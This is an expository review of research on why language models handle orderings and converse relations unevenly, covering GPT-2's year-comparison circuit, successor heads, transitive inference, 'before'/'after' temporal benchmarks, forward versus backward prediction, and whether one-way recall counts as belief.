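Nobody can work out the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from general principles, so a model with no stored link from her to him has few other ways to name him. But anyone who knows how numbers work can name a year before 1732 as easily as a year after it, without having memorised either. A model that has learned the order of the years should therefore be able to answer in both directions, even if its training text mostly used one.

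### A circuit for later years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. In their tests, the model's first choice was always valid, and the total probability of the valid years exceeded that of the invalid ones by an average of 81.7 percentage points.

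Hanna and colleagues then looked for the model's circuit for this task, the set of attention heads and MLP layers that carries it out. They used path patching, which runs the model on the original sentence but gives one component the input it would have received if the war had started in 1701. If the component matters for the comparison, it now raises the probability of years after 01, so the model puts more probability on years that are too early. If nothing changes, the component isn't part of the circuit. They tested each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers this way, then traced which earlier components fed the important ones.

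In the circuit's two main stages, a few attention heads in the middle layers copy the start year to the last position in the sentence, and then the last four MLP layers raise the scores of later years. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the network received 1701, the model kept most of its ability, with a probability difference of 72.7 points. When the experimenters swapped the two inputs, the difference fell to −36.6 points, so the model put more probability on years that were too early.

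Each neuron in these layers adds a fixed pattern of scores over the possible years, and the start year determines only the strength of that pattern. No single neuron computes "greater than", but many of these patterns add up to a cut-off between earlier and later years.

### The same circuit where an earlier year is needed

"The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" calls for a year before 32. GPT-2 small predicts later years here too. Hanna and colleagues found that it does so with the same circuit, which by itself recovers over 90% of the behaviour. Interfering with the circuit's components makes the answers better. The model makes the same mistake with dates BC, where a span that starts in 732 should end in a lower-numbered year. (One sentence in the appendix says that the model completes both prompts successfully, but this is probably a slip, since its heading and the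 main text say the opposite.)

The model seems to count upwards by default. Given a short list of random four-digit numbers from one century, it usually continues with a number above the last one. This preference fades as the list gets longer and is gone by about 20 numbers. Even when the list falls steadily, the model spreads its guesses about evenly above and below the last number.

The circuit handles only some uses of "greater than". For "1732 is smaller than 17", a higher number would be right, but the model repeats 32, using a different set of components. The circuit seems closer to a mechanism for finishing a span of time. Writers usually give the start of a war before its end, so GPT-2 would have been trained much more on predicting later years than earlier ones. This explanation is plausible, but Hanna and colleagues didn't count how often each order appears in the training data.

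This failure differs from the reversal curse in that the model already has the year it needs to compare, because the prompt contains it and the attention heads deliver it. The model lacks a way to turn that information into earlier years. Hanna and colleagues also found that the vectors entering the MLP layers were arranged in order of start year, which is all the information that "less than" would require. But they couldn't show that GPT-2 relies on this arrangement. When they removed the year information that a linear method could find in the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

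### From Monday to Tuesday

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found that some models have attention heads for "next", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" and "A" into "B". These heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion weights, but GPT-2 Large doesn't have one.

To find successor heads, the researchers took a token such as "Monday", passed it through the model's first MLP layer and then through a single attention head, and read the result as scores for the next token. A head counts as a successor head if it ranks the right successor above every other item of the same kind for more than half of the test tokens, which included numbers, days, months and letters.

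This definition counts only steps forward. A head that turned "Tuesday" into "Monday" would score about zero, so the survey can't show whether models have predecessor heads.

The successor heads are biased against going backwards. Given "fifth", such a head tends to score later ordinals higher than earlier ones, even apart from its preference for "sixth". Gould and colleagues found a consequence of this bias when they tried to edit an item's position. They had already found that items whose numbers end in the same digit, such as "2", "32" and "February" (the second month), share a direction in the model's internal vectors. Subtracting the direction for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head produce "eighth", as if it had read "seventh".

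Edits that moved an item up its sequence worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers from 20 to 29. Downward edits worked much less well, and two-thirds of those to the twenties gave a result ten too high. The directions for the digits showed no such bias in separate tests, so the bias must come from other information the head uses. As in GPT-2's circuit for years, the model's code for position could work upward or downward, but the component that reads it works better one way.

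A model trained on ordinary text benefits from developing a successor head. In each of 64 passages with numbered lists or similar sequences, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B contributed more to the right answer than any other head. Lists of references and experimental steps count up, and few documents number anything in descending order.

### Do other models use the same parts?

GPT-2 small is one old model, and its circuit may not be typical. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion weights per token. All three gave a valid later year in 99.6% of prompts like the one about the war, and correctly continued sequences such as days and months 76–81% of the time.

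Xu then picked the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the start year and replaced each head's output with its average. Accuracy on later years fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, but by less than 1 in OLMo and about 5 in OLMoE. In OLMo, the scores of valid and invalid years moved closer together, so those heads contributed something, but the rest of the network could make up for their loss. In OLMoE, heads that attend to the previous token mattered slightly more than the ones chosen for this task.

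The results for sequences were even more mixed. Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads lowered its score by 58 points, while removing the five heads chosen for the task lowered it by 2. Removing the five chosen heads in OLMo lowered its score by 81 points, but they were all in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered it by 58 on average.

These results conflict with the survey of successor heads less than they seem to. Xu chose heads by where they attend, whereas Gould and colleagues chose them by what they output, and the two methods can pick different heads. Xu also removed only attention heads, and in GPT-2 the MLP layers do the comparing. Still, other models may not find later years the way GPT-2 small does, and they may not share its trouble with earlier ones. Xu's tasks don't test whether they share that trouble, because they don't include earlier years or previous items.

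### The letter before

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested "next" and "previous" with letter puzzles. For example, "a b" changes to "a c", and the solver has to change "g h" in the same way. Most people answer "g i", replacing the last letter with its successor. In the one puzzle that used a predecessor, "c d" changed to "b d", and the solver had to change "m m n n" to "l l n n".

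The researchers gave these puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four language models. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a made-up list of symbols, and the table shows the share of correct answers across all three.

| Solver | Next letter | Next letter, with doubling | Previous letter, with doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Children | 85% | 75% | 38% |
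| GPT-4o | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 62% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 | 90% | 65% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62% | 27% | 25% |

Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the predecessor rule causes the trouble, because a successor puzzle with doubled letters was easier for most solvers. But the predecessor puzzle also changes the first letter, while the others change the last. It came fifth, after four successor puzzles that were still in the model's context, and the instructions included a successor example ("if a changes to b, then j changes to k"). A solver that had got used to moving forwards would do badly on the predecessor puzzle without having any general difficulty with "previous". The children had a similar run of successor puzzles first, and their scores fell just as sharply.

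The models did know which letter came before which. When the prompt included the alphabet, they were better at naming the letter one step before or after a given letter than the letter two steps away. Stevenson and colleagues accept that this result doesn't explain the low scores on the predecessor puzzle. More likely, the models have trouble noticing that the puzzle calls for a step backwards.

"Previous" is much harder when a model has to recall what came before in a memorised text, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's test with *Pride and Prejudice*. The sentences in a novel come in a fixed order, but unlike Bible verses, they have no numbers to show their position.

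### How one scale serves both directions

Suppose that Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cleo, and Cleo is taller than Dev. A model could store each comparison separately. Four people make twelve ordered pairs, so it would need twelve entries to answer every question of the form "Is X taller than Y?", and another twelve for "shorter". Alternatively, it could give each person a single number:

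$$s_{\text{Ana}} = 1.5, \quad s_{\text{Ben}} = 0.5, \quad s_{\text{Cleo}} = -0.5, \quad s_{\text{Dev}} = -1.5.$$

The model can then base the probability that X is taller than Y on the difference between their numbers:

$$p(X \text{ taller than } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_X - s_Y)}}.$$

The difference for Ana and Ben is 1, which gives a 73% probability that Ana is taller. The difference for Ben and Ana is −1, which gives a 27% probability that Ben is taller. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so a model that assigns a high probability to "Ana is taller than Ben" must assign a low one to "Ben is taller than Ana". It can also evaluate "Ben is shorter than Ana" without new information, provided it has learned that "shorter" reverses the sign.

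The earlier argument about training steps assumed a separate score for each direction. If the model instead places people on a single height scale, a training step on "Ana is taller than Ben" raises Ana's number and lowers Ben's. Every question about either of them uses those numbers, so the step also affects how the model scores "Ben is shorter than Ana."

The scale also lets the model compare people whom no training statement mentions together. Ana and Dev, for example, differ by 3, so the model gives a 95% probability that Ana is taller. Psychologists call this transitive inference. The probability is higher for Ana and Dev than for Ana and Ben, although a chain of reasoning from Ana to Dev would need more steps. People and animals often show the same pattern, called the symbolic distance effect, when they compare items from an order they have learned.

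### Training on neighbours only

Small transformers do learn such scales. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained a one-layer model to compare neighbouring items in hidden orderings of 10, 15 or 20 items, then tested it on all the other pairs. At its peak, the model generalised to those pairs, and its vectors for the items lay close to a single line in the right order; with 15 items, position along the line had a correlation of 0.96 with true rank. Accuracy declined with further training.

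Singh offers a proof that training should favour a line. It assumes that the model reads one number from each item's vector, and that neighbours' numbers must differ by at least some margin. Weight decay favours the shortest vectors that meet this condition, so any part of a vector that doesn't affect its number shrinks to zero. The numbers also end up evenly spaced and centred on zero. For the four people above, with a margin of 1, the squares of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 add up to 5, while those of the equally correct values 3, 2, 1 and 0 add up to 14.

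The proof assumes that the model assigns each item a single number and compares those numbers, which already guarantees that it gets the converse right. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can infer the converse, because Singh trained it on every neighbouring pair in both orders, teaching it both that A comes before B and that B comes after A. The model had to infer only the comparisons between distant items.

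The same is true of *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a two-layer transformer on neighbouring pairs from an ordering of seven images. When the ordering stayed the same throughout training, the model stored it in its weights and could compare distant images. When each example had a new ordering, with the comparisons in the prompt, the model learned to find the matching pair and copy its label. It failed on distant pairs unless one image was at an end of the ordering.

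Models in this second setting could learn to compare distant pairs only if training included such pairs or if the researchers first trained them on a task about linear relationships. In this experiment, transitive inference worked better when the ordering was stored in the weights, whereas a fact about family relations is usually easier to reverse when it is in the prompt.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found signs of both approaches in large language models. They tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and on invented ones, such as people by height, for which the prompt gave the comparisons between neighbours. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in familiar orderings and fell with distance in invented ones, as one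 would expect if models compare familiar items by their positions on a scale but work through new comparisons step by step. Forty people who learned an ordering of pictures showed the same two patterns.

They also provide the causal evidence that Hanna and colleagues lacked. In Qwen3-32B, they found the vector direction that encoded a US state's population rank and erased it at every layer. The model's direct answers about the states got worse, but its accuracy didn't drop when it reasoned step by step about comparisons in the prompt. Disabling 32 attention heads that read those comparisons had roughly the opposite effect. So a large pretrained model does use a rank representation, at least for some familiar orderings.

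When the prompt reversed a familiar ordering, for example by stating that trucks are larger than windmills, models answering directly often kept to the order they had learned. Letting them reason first raised accuracy on reversed orderings in 98 of 110 combinations of model and topic.

Russin and colleagues asked only whether one item ranked above another. Their results show that models can compare items on a scale, but not whether models answer as well when the question uses "smaller" instead of "larger".

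### Teaching "less than" in one order

A stricter test is to train a model only on true statements of the form "v1 < v2" and then ask it whether v2 < v1. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*. They added new tokens to each model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those tokens, so the rest of the network, including whatever it had already learned about "<", stayed the same.

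At first, the models were trained only on neighbours, and every comparison was true. Llama then got 1% of the reversed questions right and at least 97% of the questions about distant pairs in the trained order. A model that accepted every comparison would get nearly the same scores, since the reversed statements were all false and the distant ones were all true. Llama's scores therefore probably show neither a perfect grasp of transitivity nor a complete failure to grasp asymmetry.

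A second version added more varied examples. For the test of asymmetry, these seem to have been all 45 true comparisons between ten items, plus ten statements that an item is not less than itself. (That would explain why Shaki and colleagues give 18% as the score for answering "no" as often as in training, since 10 out of 55 is 18%.) The models then had to reject reversed comparisons, with these results:

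| Distance between the items | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 17% |
| 3 | 19% | 28% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 7 | 56% | 55% |
| 9 | 97% | 77% |

If that reconstruction is right, the models could have fitted the training data simply by accepting any comparison between two different items. A model that did only this would score zero at every distance. The scores rose with distance, which suggests that the models had also learned something like a scale, though one too imprecise to separate neighbours. The trained vectors support this, since their averages over ten runs lay along a curve in the right order, much as Llama's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99 do.

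But the 97% comes from a single pair, the first item and the last. In training, the last item was never less than any other, so a model could learn to reject any comparison that starts with it without considering the other item. The middle distances are a better guide, and there the models were right about half the time. With the facts in the prompt instead of the weights, Llama got 48% of reversed questions right, about what guessing would give.

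Shaki and colleagues also found that Llama could often reverse statements of equality, with 62–75% accuracy depending on the set-up and the distance. They argue that the reversal curse is therefore a linguistic phenomenon, caused by the ambiguity of "is". This doesn't follow, because their questions always contain both items and need only a yes or a no, while the reversal curse is a failure to produce the missing name. The curse also appears in sentences that don't depend on "is", such as the instructions in Berglund and colleagues' third experiment.

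### When does an ordering work both ways?

A model handles an ordering in both directions when it places each item on a single scale and the question gives both items to compare. Training in either direction then adjusts the same positions. For new items, training also seems to require some examples of false comparisons, since training only on true ones doesn't teach the model to reject any.

A model can do better in one direction than the other when it has to produce an item. A scale makes it possible to find an earlier year or the previous day, but the model also needs weights that turn a position on the scale into the right output. Next-token training builds those weights for the steps that occur in text. GPT-2 small could complete a span of years forwards but not backwards, even though its vectors for the years were in order.

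An ordering also helps little when a model has no information about where the items fall in it. Danger is a matter of degree, yet models trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" in only that order mostly couldn't recall "femp" when given "glon". Even a model that represented degrees of danger well could narrow the answer only to things more dangerous than "glon", and there could be many of them.

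Training two small models on invented events with known dates would test more directly whether text order causes the one-way circuits. One model would be trained only on sentences that give the start year first, and the other on equal numbers of sentences in each order. If text order is the cause, only the second model should learn to produce earlier years, and path patching could show whether it uses one circuit for both directions or a separate circuit for each.

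## Do models treat "before" and "after" alike?

"Before" and "after" are converses, like "parent of" and "child of", but time adds a complication. Events happen in one order, and a text can mention them in another. Suppose that Ana moved house and later changed jobs. A writer can use either word to match the two orders or to cross them:

| Sentence | Event mentioned first |
|---|---|
| Ana moved house before she changed jobs. | the earlier one |
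| After Ana moved house, she changed jobs. | the earlier one |
| Ana changed jobs after she moved house. | the later one |
| Before Ana changed jobs, she moved house. | the later one |

All four sentences state the same fact. A model that ignored the time words and always treated the event mentioned first as the earlier one would get the top two right and the bottom two wrong. On a test that used only the first and third sentences, it would seem to understand "before" but not "after".

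A real test can have the same problem. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 open models sentences about invented events, such as "Daxday happened once Wugfest took place", and asked which event started first. Always choosing the event mentioned first would score 92.5% for words like "before" and "then", but only 56.4% for words like "after" and "once", because most words in the second group can also open a sentence, which changes the order of mention. Many of the models were more accurate on one group than the other, but Brubaker and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were using this shortcut.

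### Three reasons for a wrong answer

The story "Nadia's interview went badly. The firm had shortlisted her weeks earlier" mentions the interview first, although the shortlisting happened first.

A model biased toward answering "yes" might do so both when asked whether the interview came before the shortlisting and when asked whether it came after. Telling the story in chronological order wouldn't prevent this contradiction.

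A model that relies on the order in which a story mentions events would answer that the interview came before the shortlisting and not after it. These answers are consistent with each other, but both are wrong. The model would answer correctly if the story were told in chronological order.

A different problem appears when the prompt doesn't contain the story and the model has to rely on stored knowledge that it can recall in only one direction. In this temporal version of the reversal curse, a model might recall which job came after Nadia's first one but not which job came before her second.

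### Preferences for an answer word

An early study, *Unveiling Divergent Inductive Biases of LLMs on Temporal Data* (Kishore and He, 2024), reports that GPT-3.5 leaned towards "after" and GPT-4 towards "before". Kishore and He gave each model a passage and two events, and asked whether the first event came before or after the second. The passage stated some of the events explicitly, and the model had to infer the others.

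The evidence for these preferences is uneven. On about 11,650 pairs with implicit events, GPT-3.5 answered "after" 53% of the time, although that was right for only 42% of the pairs. GPT-4 answered "before" 58% of the time, which is also how often "before" was right. GPT-4 did favor "before" on the 1,576 explicit pairs, answering it 67% of the time. The paper gives two counts of the right answers for these pairs, but "before" was right for at most 58% of them.

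Kishore and He also turned each pair into two statements, one with "before" and one with "after", and asked whether each was true. On implicit events, GPT-3.5 gave both statements the same answer in 83.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 67.1%, whereas random guessing would give matching answers half the time. GPT-3.5 mostly answered "true" to both and GPT-4 mostly answered "false" to both, so these contradictions reflect a bias toward one answer more than a judgment about the order of events. On explicit events, the answers matched in 94.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 but only 32.4% for GPT-4.

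Both models are now obsolete, but the problem remains. In *Temporal Token Matters*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that changing "before" to "after" in a question can still lead models to give inconsistent answers. Using path patching, they found a small set of attention heads that affect the answer and attend either to time words or to the markers that separate parts of the prompt. Adjusting these heads' attention improved performance, so some of the errors may occur because the word "before" or "after" has too little influence on the answer.

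### Stories told out of order

To study whole stories, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 narratives and asked five models how every event in each one related in time to every other. The models had to choose from 13 relations, including "before", "after", "during" and "overlaps". In 24% of the pairs where one event was wholly before the other, the story told the later event first. These pairs were harder for all four models that gave a reasonable number of usable answers:

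| Model | Told in order of events | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 25.7% | 17.5% |

The scores are low partly because of the answer format. The models had to write a large grid of symbols, and if a row had one extra symbol, every answer in it counted as wrong. When DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini answered a reversed pair wrongly, about three-quarters of their errors matched the order in which the events were told, compared with 47% of Qwen's.

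Sakhawat and colleagues then ran a regression that controlled for the distance between the two events in the text and for the correct relation. They found no significant effect of reversed telling in any of the four models, but they point out that this analysis couldn't have detected the effect.

The reason is that each story came with a numbered list of its events, and the scoring used each pair once, in list order. For example, one item might be how event 3 relates to event 7. The correct answer is "before" if event 3 happened first and "after" if event 7 did. So for these pairs, the correct answer depends only on whether the list order matches the order in which the events happened. The list order also matched the order of telling for 93% of all pairs. Controlling for the correct answer meant comparing pairs with the same answer, and nearly all of those appeared in the story in the same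 direction relative to the order in which they happened.

The researchers therefore tested whether reversing both the list and the telling did more harm than their separate effects would predict. It did in DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, where the odds of a correct answer were between a tenth and a quarter of those predicted. The effect in GPT-6-Luna was in the same direction but wasn't significant.

Of DeepSeek's usable answers, 91–92% were correct unless the story and the list were both reversed, when accuracy fell to 74%. This is good evidence against a simple preference for "before", because the correct answer was "after" whenever the list was reversed, and DeepSeek usually gave it when the story told the events in order. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling to 71% when both were reversed.

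When the list was reversed, Gemini scored only 38% if the story told the events in order and 23% if it didn't. Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that it relied on positions in the list, but a preference for the answer "before" would also explain these scores, since the correct answer in these cases was always "after". Asking about each pair in both list orders would distinguish between the two explanations.

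The experiment used models that were cheap to run and cost $8.84 in total, so its results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Stories with many flashbacks also tended to have more events, which itself made them harder.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that models locate facts in a prompt by their order of mention, which may explain why the order of telling matters so much. The experimenters gave models lists of facts about people and used an internal vector that stood for one place in the list to steer them towards the fact mentioned there. In a Qwen model, this worked 82–95% of the time for the first fact but less often for facts in the middle. If models keep track of events in a story the same way, they already have the order of telling but must work out the order in which the events happened from other clues. But the experiment used lists of separate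 facts, so it only suggests how models might handle stories.

### When pictures show the order of events

Pictures can show the order of events without words. *Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) gave models short sequences of images from cartoons, films and photo albums, then asked whether a statement about two of the events was true. Each false statement was a true one with the two events swapped.

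The table shows the averages for the five best models. A is the event that happened first. The rates for false statements are calculated from the reported accuracies by counting every wrong answer as "true".

| Form of a true statement | Accepted when true | Accepted when false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | 67.8% | 40.3% | 27.5 points |
| B after A | 67.2% | 48.0% | 19.2 points |
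| A. Then, B | 71.5% | 49.5% | 22.0 points |
| B. Earlier, A | 74.8% | 61.5% | 13.3 points |
| A. B. (no time word) | 72.9% | 65.6% | 7.3 points |

The models accepted more than half of the statements on average, although only half were true. The last column largely separates this tendency to answer "true" from the ability to distinguish true statements from false ones. The models did better with "before" than with "after", and better with "then" than with "earlier". In both comparisons, the easier wording mentions the events in the order they happened.

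The same holds for each of the five models separately, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o rejected most of the "before" statements, so a preference for answering "true" can't be the cause. Song and colleagues note that people also find stories easier to follow when events are told in the order they happened.

However, the test never used sentences like "After A, B", which mention the events in the order they happened, so it can't show whether the models had trouble with the word "after" or with the reversed order of mention. The models were also fairly poor at the task overall, averaging 63.8% accuracy for "before" and 59.6% for "after", while people scored 82.5% on statements about two events.

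### Asking the opposite question

A developer can try to reduce contradictions by having the model consider both questions before it answers either. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) describes a three-step way to do this. Given a question such as whether a couple married after moving to Maine, the model first writes a counterfactual version, here by changing "after" to "before". It then answers the new question. Finally, it reconsiders the original question in light of that answer and the constraint that the two relations can't both hold.

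They tested this on two sets of questions about the order of events. One came from Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, who had found incoherent answers in at least 27% of models' predictions. The other, TRACIE, asks about implicit events. These are the results for Llama-3 8B:

| Test | Prompt | Accuracy | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit events | Direct answer | 65.4% | 57.6% |
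| Explicit events | Step-by-step reasoning | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Explicit events | Counterfactual consistency | 75.9% | 32.7% |
| Implicit events (TRACIE) | Direct answer | 57.4% | 75.2% |
| Implicit events (TRACIE) | Step-by-step reasoning | 63.0% | 56.0% |
| Implicit events (TRACIE) | Counterfactual consistency | 68.8% | 39.8% |

These gains are large, but "inconsistency" has an unusual meaning here. Kim and Hwang count a group of closely related questions as inconsistent if the model gets any of them wrong. A pair therefore counts as inconsistent when the model gets both questions wrong, even though its two answers agree with each other.

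The accuracy scores make it possible to estimate how many pairs contained a real contradiction. If all the questions come in pairs with opposite answers, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share with both right} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share with exactly one right}).$$

When asked directly about explicit events, the model answered both questions correctly for 42.4% of the pairs. Its accuracy was 65.4%, so it got exactly one right for 46% of the pairs, which is a contradiction, and both wrong for about 12%. With counterfactual prompting, contradictions fell to 17%, but pairs with both answers wrong rose to about 16%. On TRACIE, by the same calculation, contradictions fell from 65% to 17% and pairs with both answers wrong rose from 10% to 23%. The method greatly reduces contradictions, but sometimes by making the model wrong about both questions.

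It is also unlikely to help much when a model relies on the order of telling, because such a model already gives consistent answers. Only 0.3% of DeepSeek's pairs of answers about the stories contradicted each other, but a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

Reversing the model's answer to the counterfactual question worked less well than letting the model reconsider. The method also helped little on questions involving specific years, which require arithmetic more than an understanding of "before" and "after".

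### Sequences stored in the weights

All these tests give the model the events in its prompt. In *Temporal Referential Consistency*, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025) instead tested knowledge stored in the model. They asked models where the historian Jaroslav Pelikan worked right before January 1949, and where he worked right before Concordia Seminary. The answer to both is Valparaiso University, because he joined the seminary in January 1949.

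With a few worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 36.4% of such questions correctly when the question named an event, but 25.4% when it gave a date. It gave the same answer to both versions 33.8% of the time. This would make sense if models store a career partly as a sequence of employers, without reliably linking each employer to its dates.

If so, recalling the previous employer might be harder than recalling the next one, just as GPT-4 could continue *Pride and Prejudice* much better than it could produce the preceding sentence. The main scores combine "right before" with "right after", so they don't show whether it is. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would be an easy way to check whether models learn the order of events in only one direction.

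### Does the direction of time come from training?

Next-token training runs from earlier words to later ones, which might give models a built-in sense of direction. To measure the small gap between forward and backward prediction mentioned earlier, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of identical models, one on ordinary text and the other on reversed text. At 405 million weights, the backward model's loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. Backward prediction was also worse in the six other languages in their main comparison. The gap tended to grow with model size and with the amount of text the model could process at once, so it probably depends on links between distant words.

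A perfect model would have no such gap, as Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written like "3 × 4 = 12". Reading forwards, the 3 and the 4 each have a probability of 1/9, and the answer is then certain. Reading backwards, 12 of the 81 products end in 2. Of those 12, four have 1 as their first digit, and one of those four has 4 as its second factor. The 3 is then certain. Both directions give the whole expression the same probability:

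$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{9}\times 1 \;=\; \frac{1}{81} \;=\; \frac{12}{81}\times\frac{4}{12}\times\frac{1}{4}\times 1.$$

But one direction can be much harder to learn. When Papadopoulos and colleagues replaced the digits with prime numbers below 100,000, the best possible loss was 17.64 in both directions. The forward model, which had to multiply, reached a loss of 22.2, while the backward model, which had to factor the product, reached 30.2.

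Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that next-token training is "direction-blind", meaning that the training objective itself gives no advantage to text that runs forwards. The proof reverses both the text and the mask that hides later tokens from the model. Each token's prediction then depends on the same other tokens as before, so the loss is unchanged.

It doesn't show that a model with its usual mask can learn reversed text as well as forward text, because on reversed text the model has to predict each token from the words that originally came after it. Sahasrabudhe nevertheless concludes that models trained on forward and reversed text should have indistinguishable learning curves, but the losses Papadopoulos and colleagues measured are evidence against this.

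Their results fit well with the more modest claim that the objective is neutral, but ordinary text contains patterns that are easier to learn forwards, so the same objective produces a slightly better model in that direction. Sahasrabudhe also suggests that any preference for one direction probably comes from the data or from later training.

A training objective that favors neither direction can still teach a model a relation in only one direction. A model trained on reversed text should also show the reversal curse, but in the opposite direction. Sahasrabudhe attributes part of the curse to the symmetry of the objective, but this seems mistaken, because each sentence trains the model to predict one item from the other and not the reverse, whichever way the text runs.

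Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that text is easier to predict forwards because people learn and use language in that direction, so forms that are simple to process forwards are more likely to survive. This explanation is speculative, and it concerns language in general, not the order of events. Their loss figures cover every token, including grammar and parts of words, so they don't measure how much of the gap between forward and backward prediction comes from stories told in chronological order.

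More direct evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who found that the order of sentences in ordinary training text is only weakly correlated with the order of events, so such text gives models only weak evidence that the event mentioned first happened first. Guessing that it did can still be useful when a story gives no other clue. In the stories by Sakhawat and colleagues, this guess would be right for 76% of the pairs in which one event came wholly before the other. Particular phrases, such as the spans of years that GPT-2 small completes forwards but not backwards, may also favor one order much more strongly than text as a whole.

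## What does a one-way answer say about a model's beliefs, and how should tests allow for it?

Suppose a model has learned "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" and can name the piece when asked about him, but can't name him when asked about the piece. Does it believe that Hawthorne composed it? Both questions are about the same fact, so it seems that the model should be able to answer both if it believes this and neither if it doesn't.

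The model might lack the belief and have learned only to write certain words after others. It might have the belief but be unable to retrieve it when given the title. Or it might be disposed to answer correctly only when given the name, in which case "belief" describes what it has learned rather poorly.

### Does the model lack the belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief. The representation should be accurate, be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model writes. Coherence includes converses, so a model that believes "the cup is to the right of the dog" should believe "the dog is to the left of the cup" just as strongly. The paper cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that isolated "beliefs" that don't cohere with one another aren't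 really beliefs.

By this standard, a fact that a model can use in only one direction is a poor candidate for a belief. The probability test by Berglund and colleagues supports this conclusion. In the reverse direction, their fine-tuned models gave the right name no more probability than a random one, so there was no sign of even a weak belief in the reversed statement.

But Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree and point out that people aren't perfectly coherent either. The models also do more than repeat a sentence. They answer new wordings of the forward question, and if the name came first in training, they usually pick the right name from a list.

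For facts stored in a model's weights, the reversal curse is probably a failure of recall, since models usually infer the converse when the original statement is in the prompt. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, classes the curse as a failure of logic, which is misleading for these facts because it suggests that the model has the premise and fails to draw the conclusion.

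We could fairly say that a model lacks the belief if it also failed every other test of the fact, such as recognising the right answer, rejecting a false one, or using the fact as a step in an argument. Facts that a model learned with the description first come closest to this. Llama-3 8B could usually name the person when given only the description. But Lin and colleagues found that it did little better than chance when they added four names to choose from, including the right one, so the ability looks more like a habit than a belief.

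### Does it have the belief but fail to reach it?

People often fail to recall a name they know. We don't conclude that they have lost the belief, since the name may come back a minute later or when someone mentions it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* makes this case for language models by separating two properties of a fact. A model "encodes" a fact if it can complete it in at least one setting that closely resembles the original text. It "knows" the fact only if it answers correctly in every tested wording and in both directions. In symbols, where g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that are correct,

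$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5, \qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5.$$

The paper tests each fact with a set of completion tasks and four questions, two direct and two reverse. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. The paper compares encoding a fact but needing reasoning to recall it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

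This is good evidence that models store many facts that they fail to produce on request. It is weaker evidence that they store the converses, because both completion tasks give the model the earlier part of a passage and test it on something that comes later, so a model that stored only the forward link would pass. Calling the whole fact "encoded" because a model passes these tasks assumes that the two directions are stored as one item, which is the point in dispute.

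Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction for diffusion models, between availability and reachability. In their terms, a reverse association can be available because the architecture can represent it, but unreachable because an edit made from one name doesn't take effect when the question starts from the other. Availability in this sense means only that the network could store the association, which is a much weaker claim than that it has the belief.

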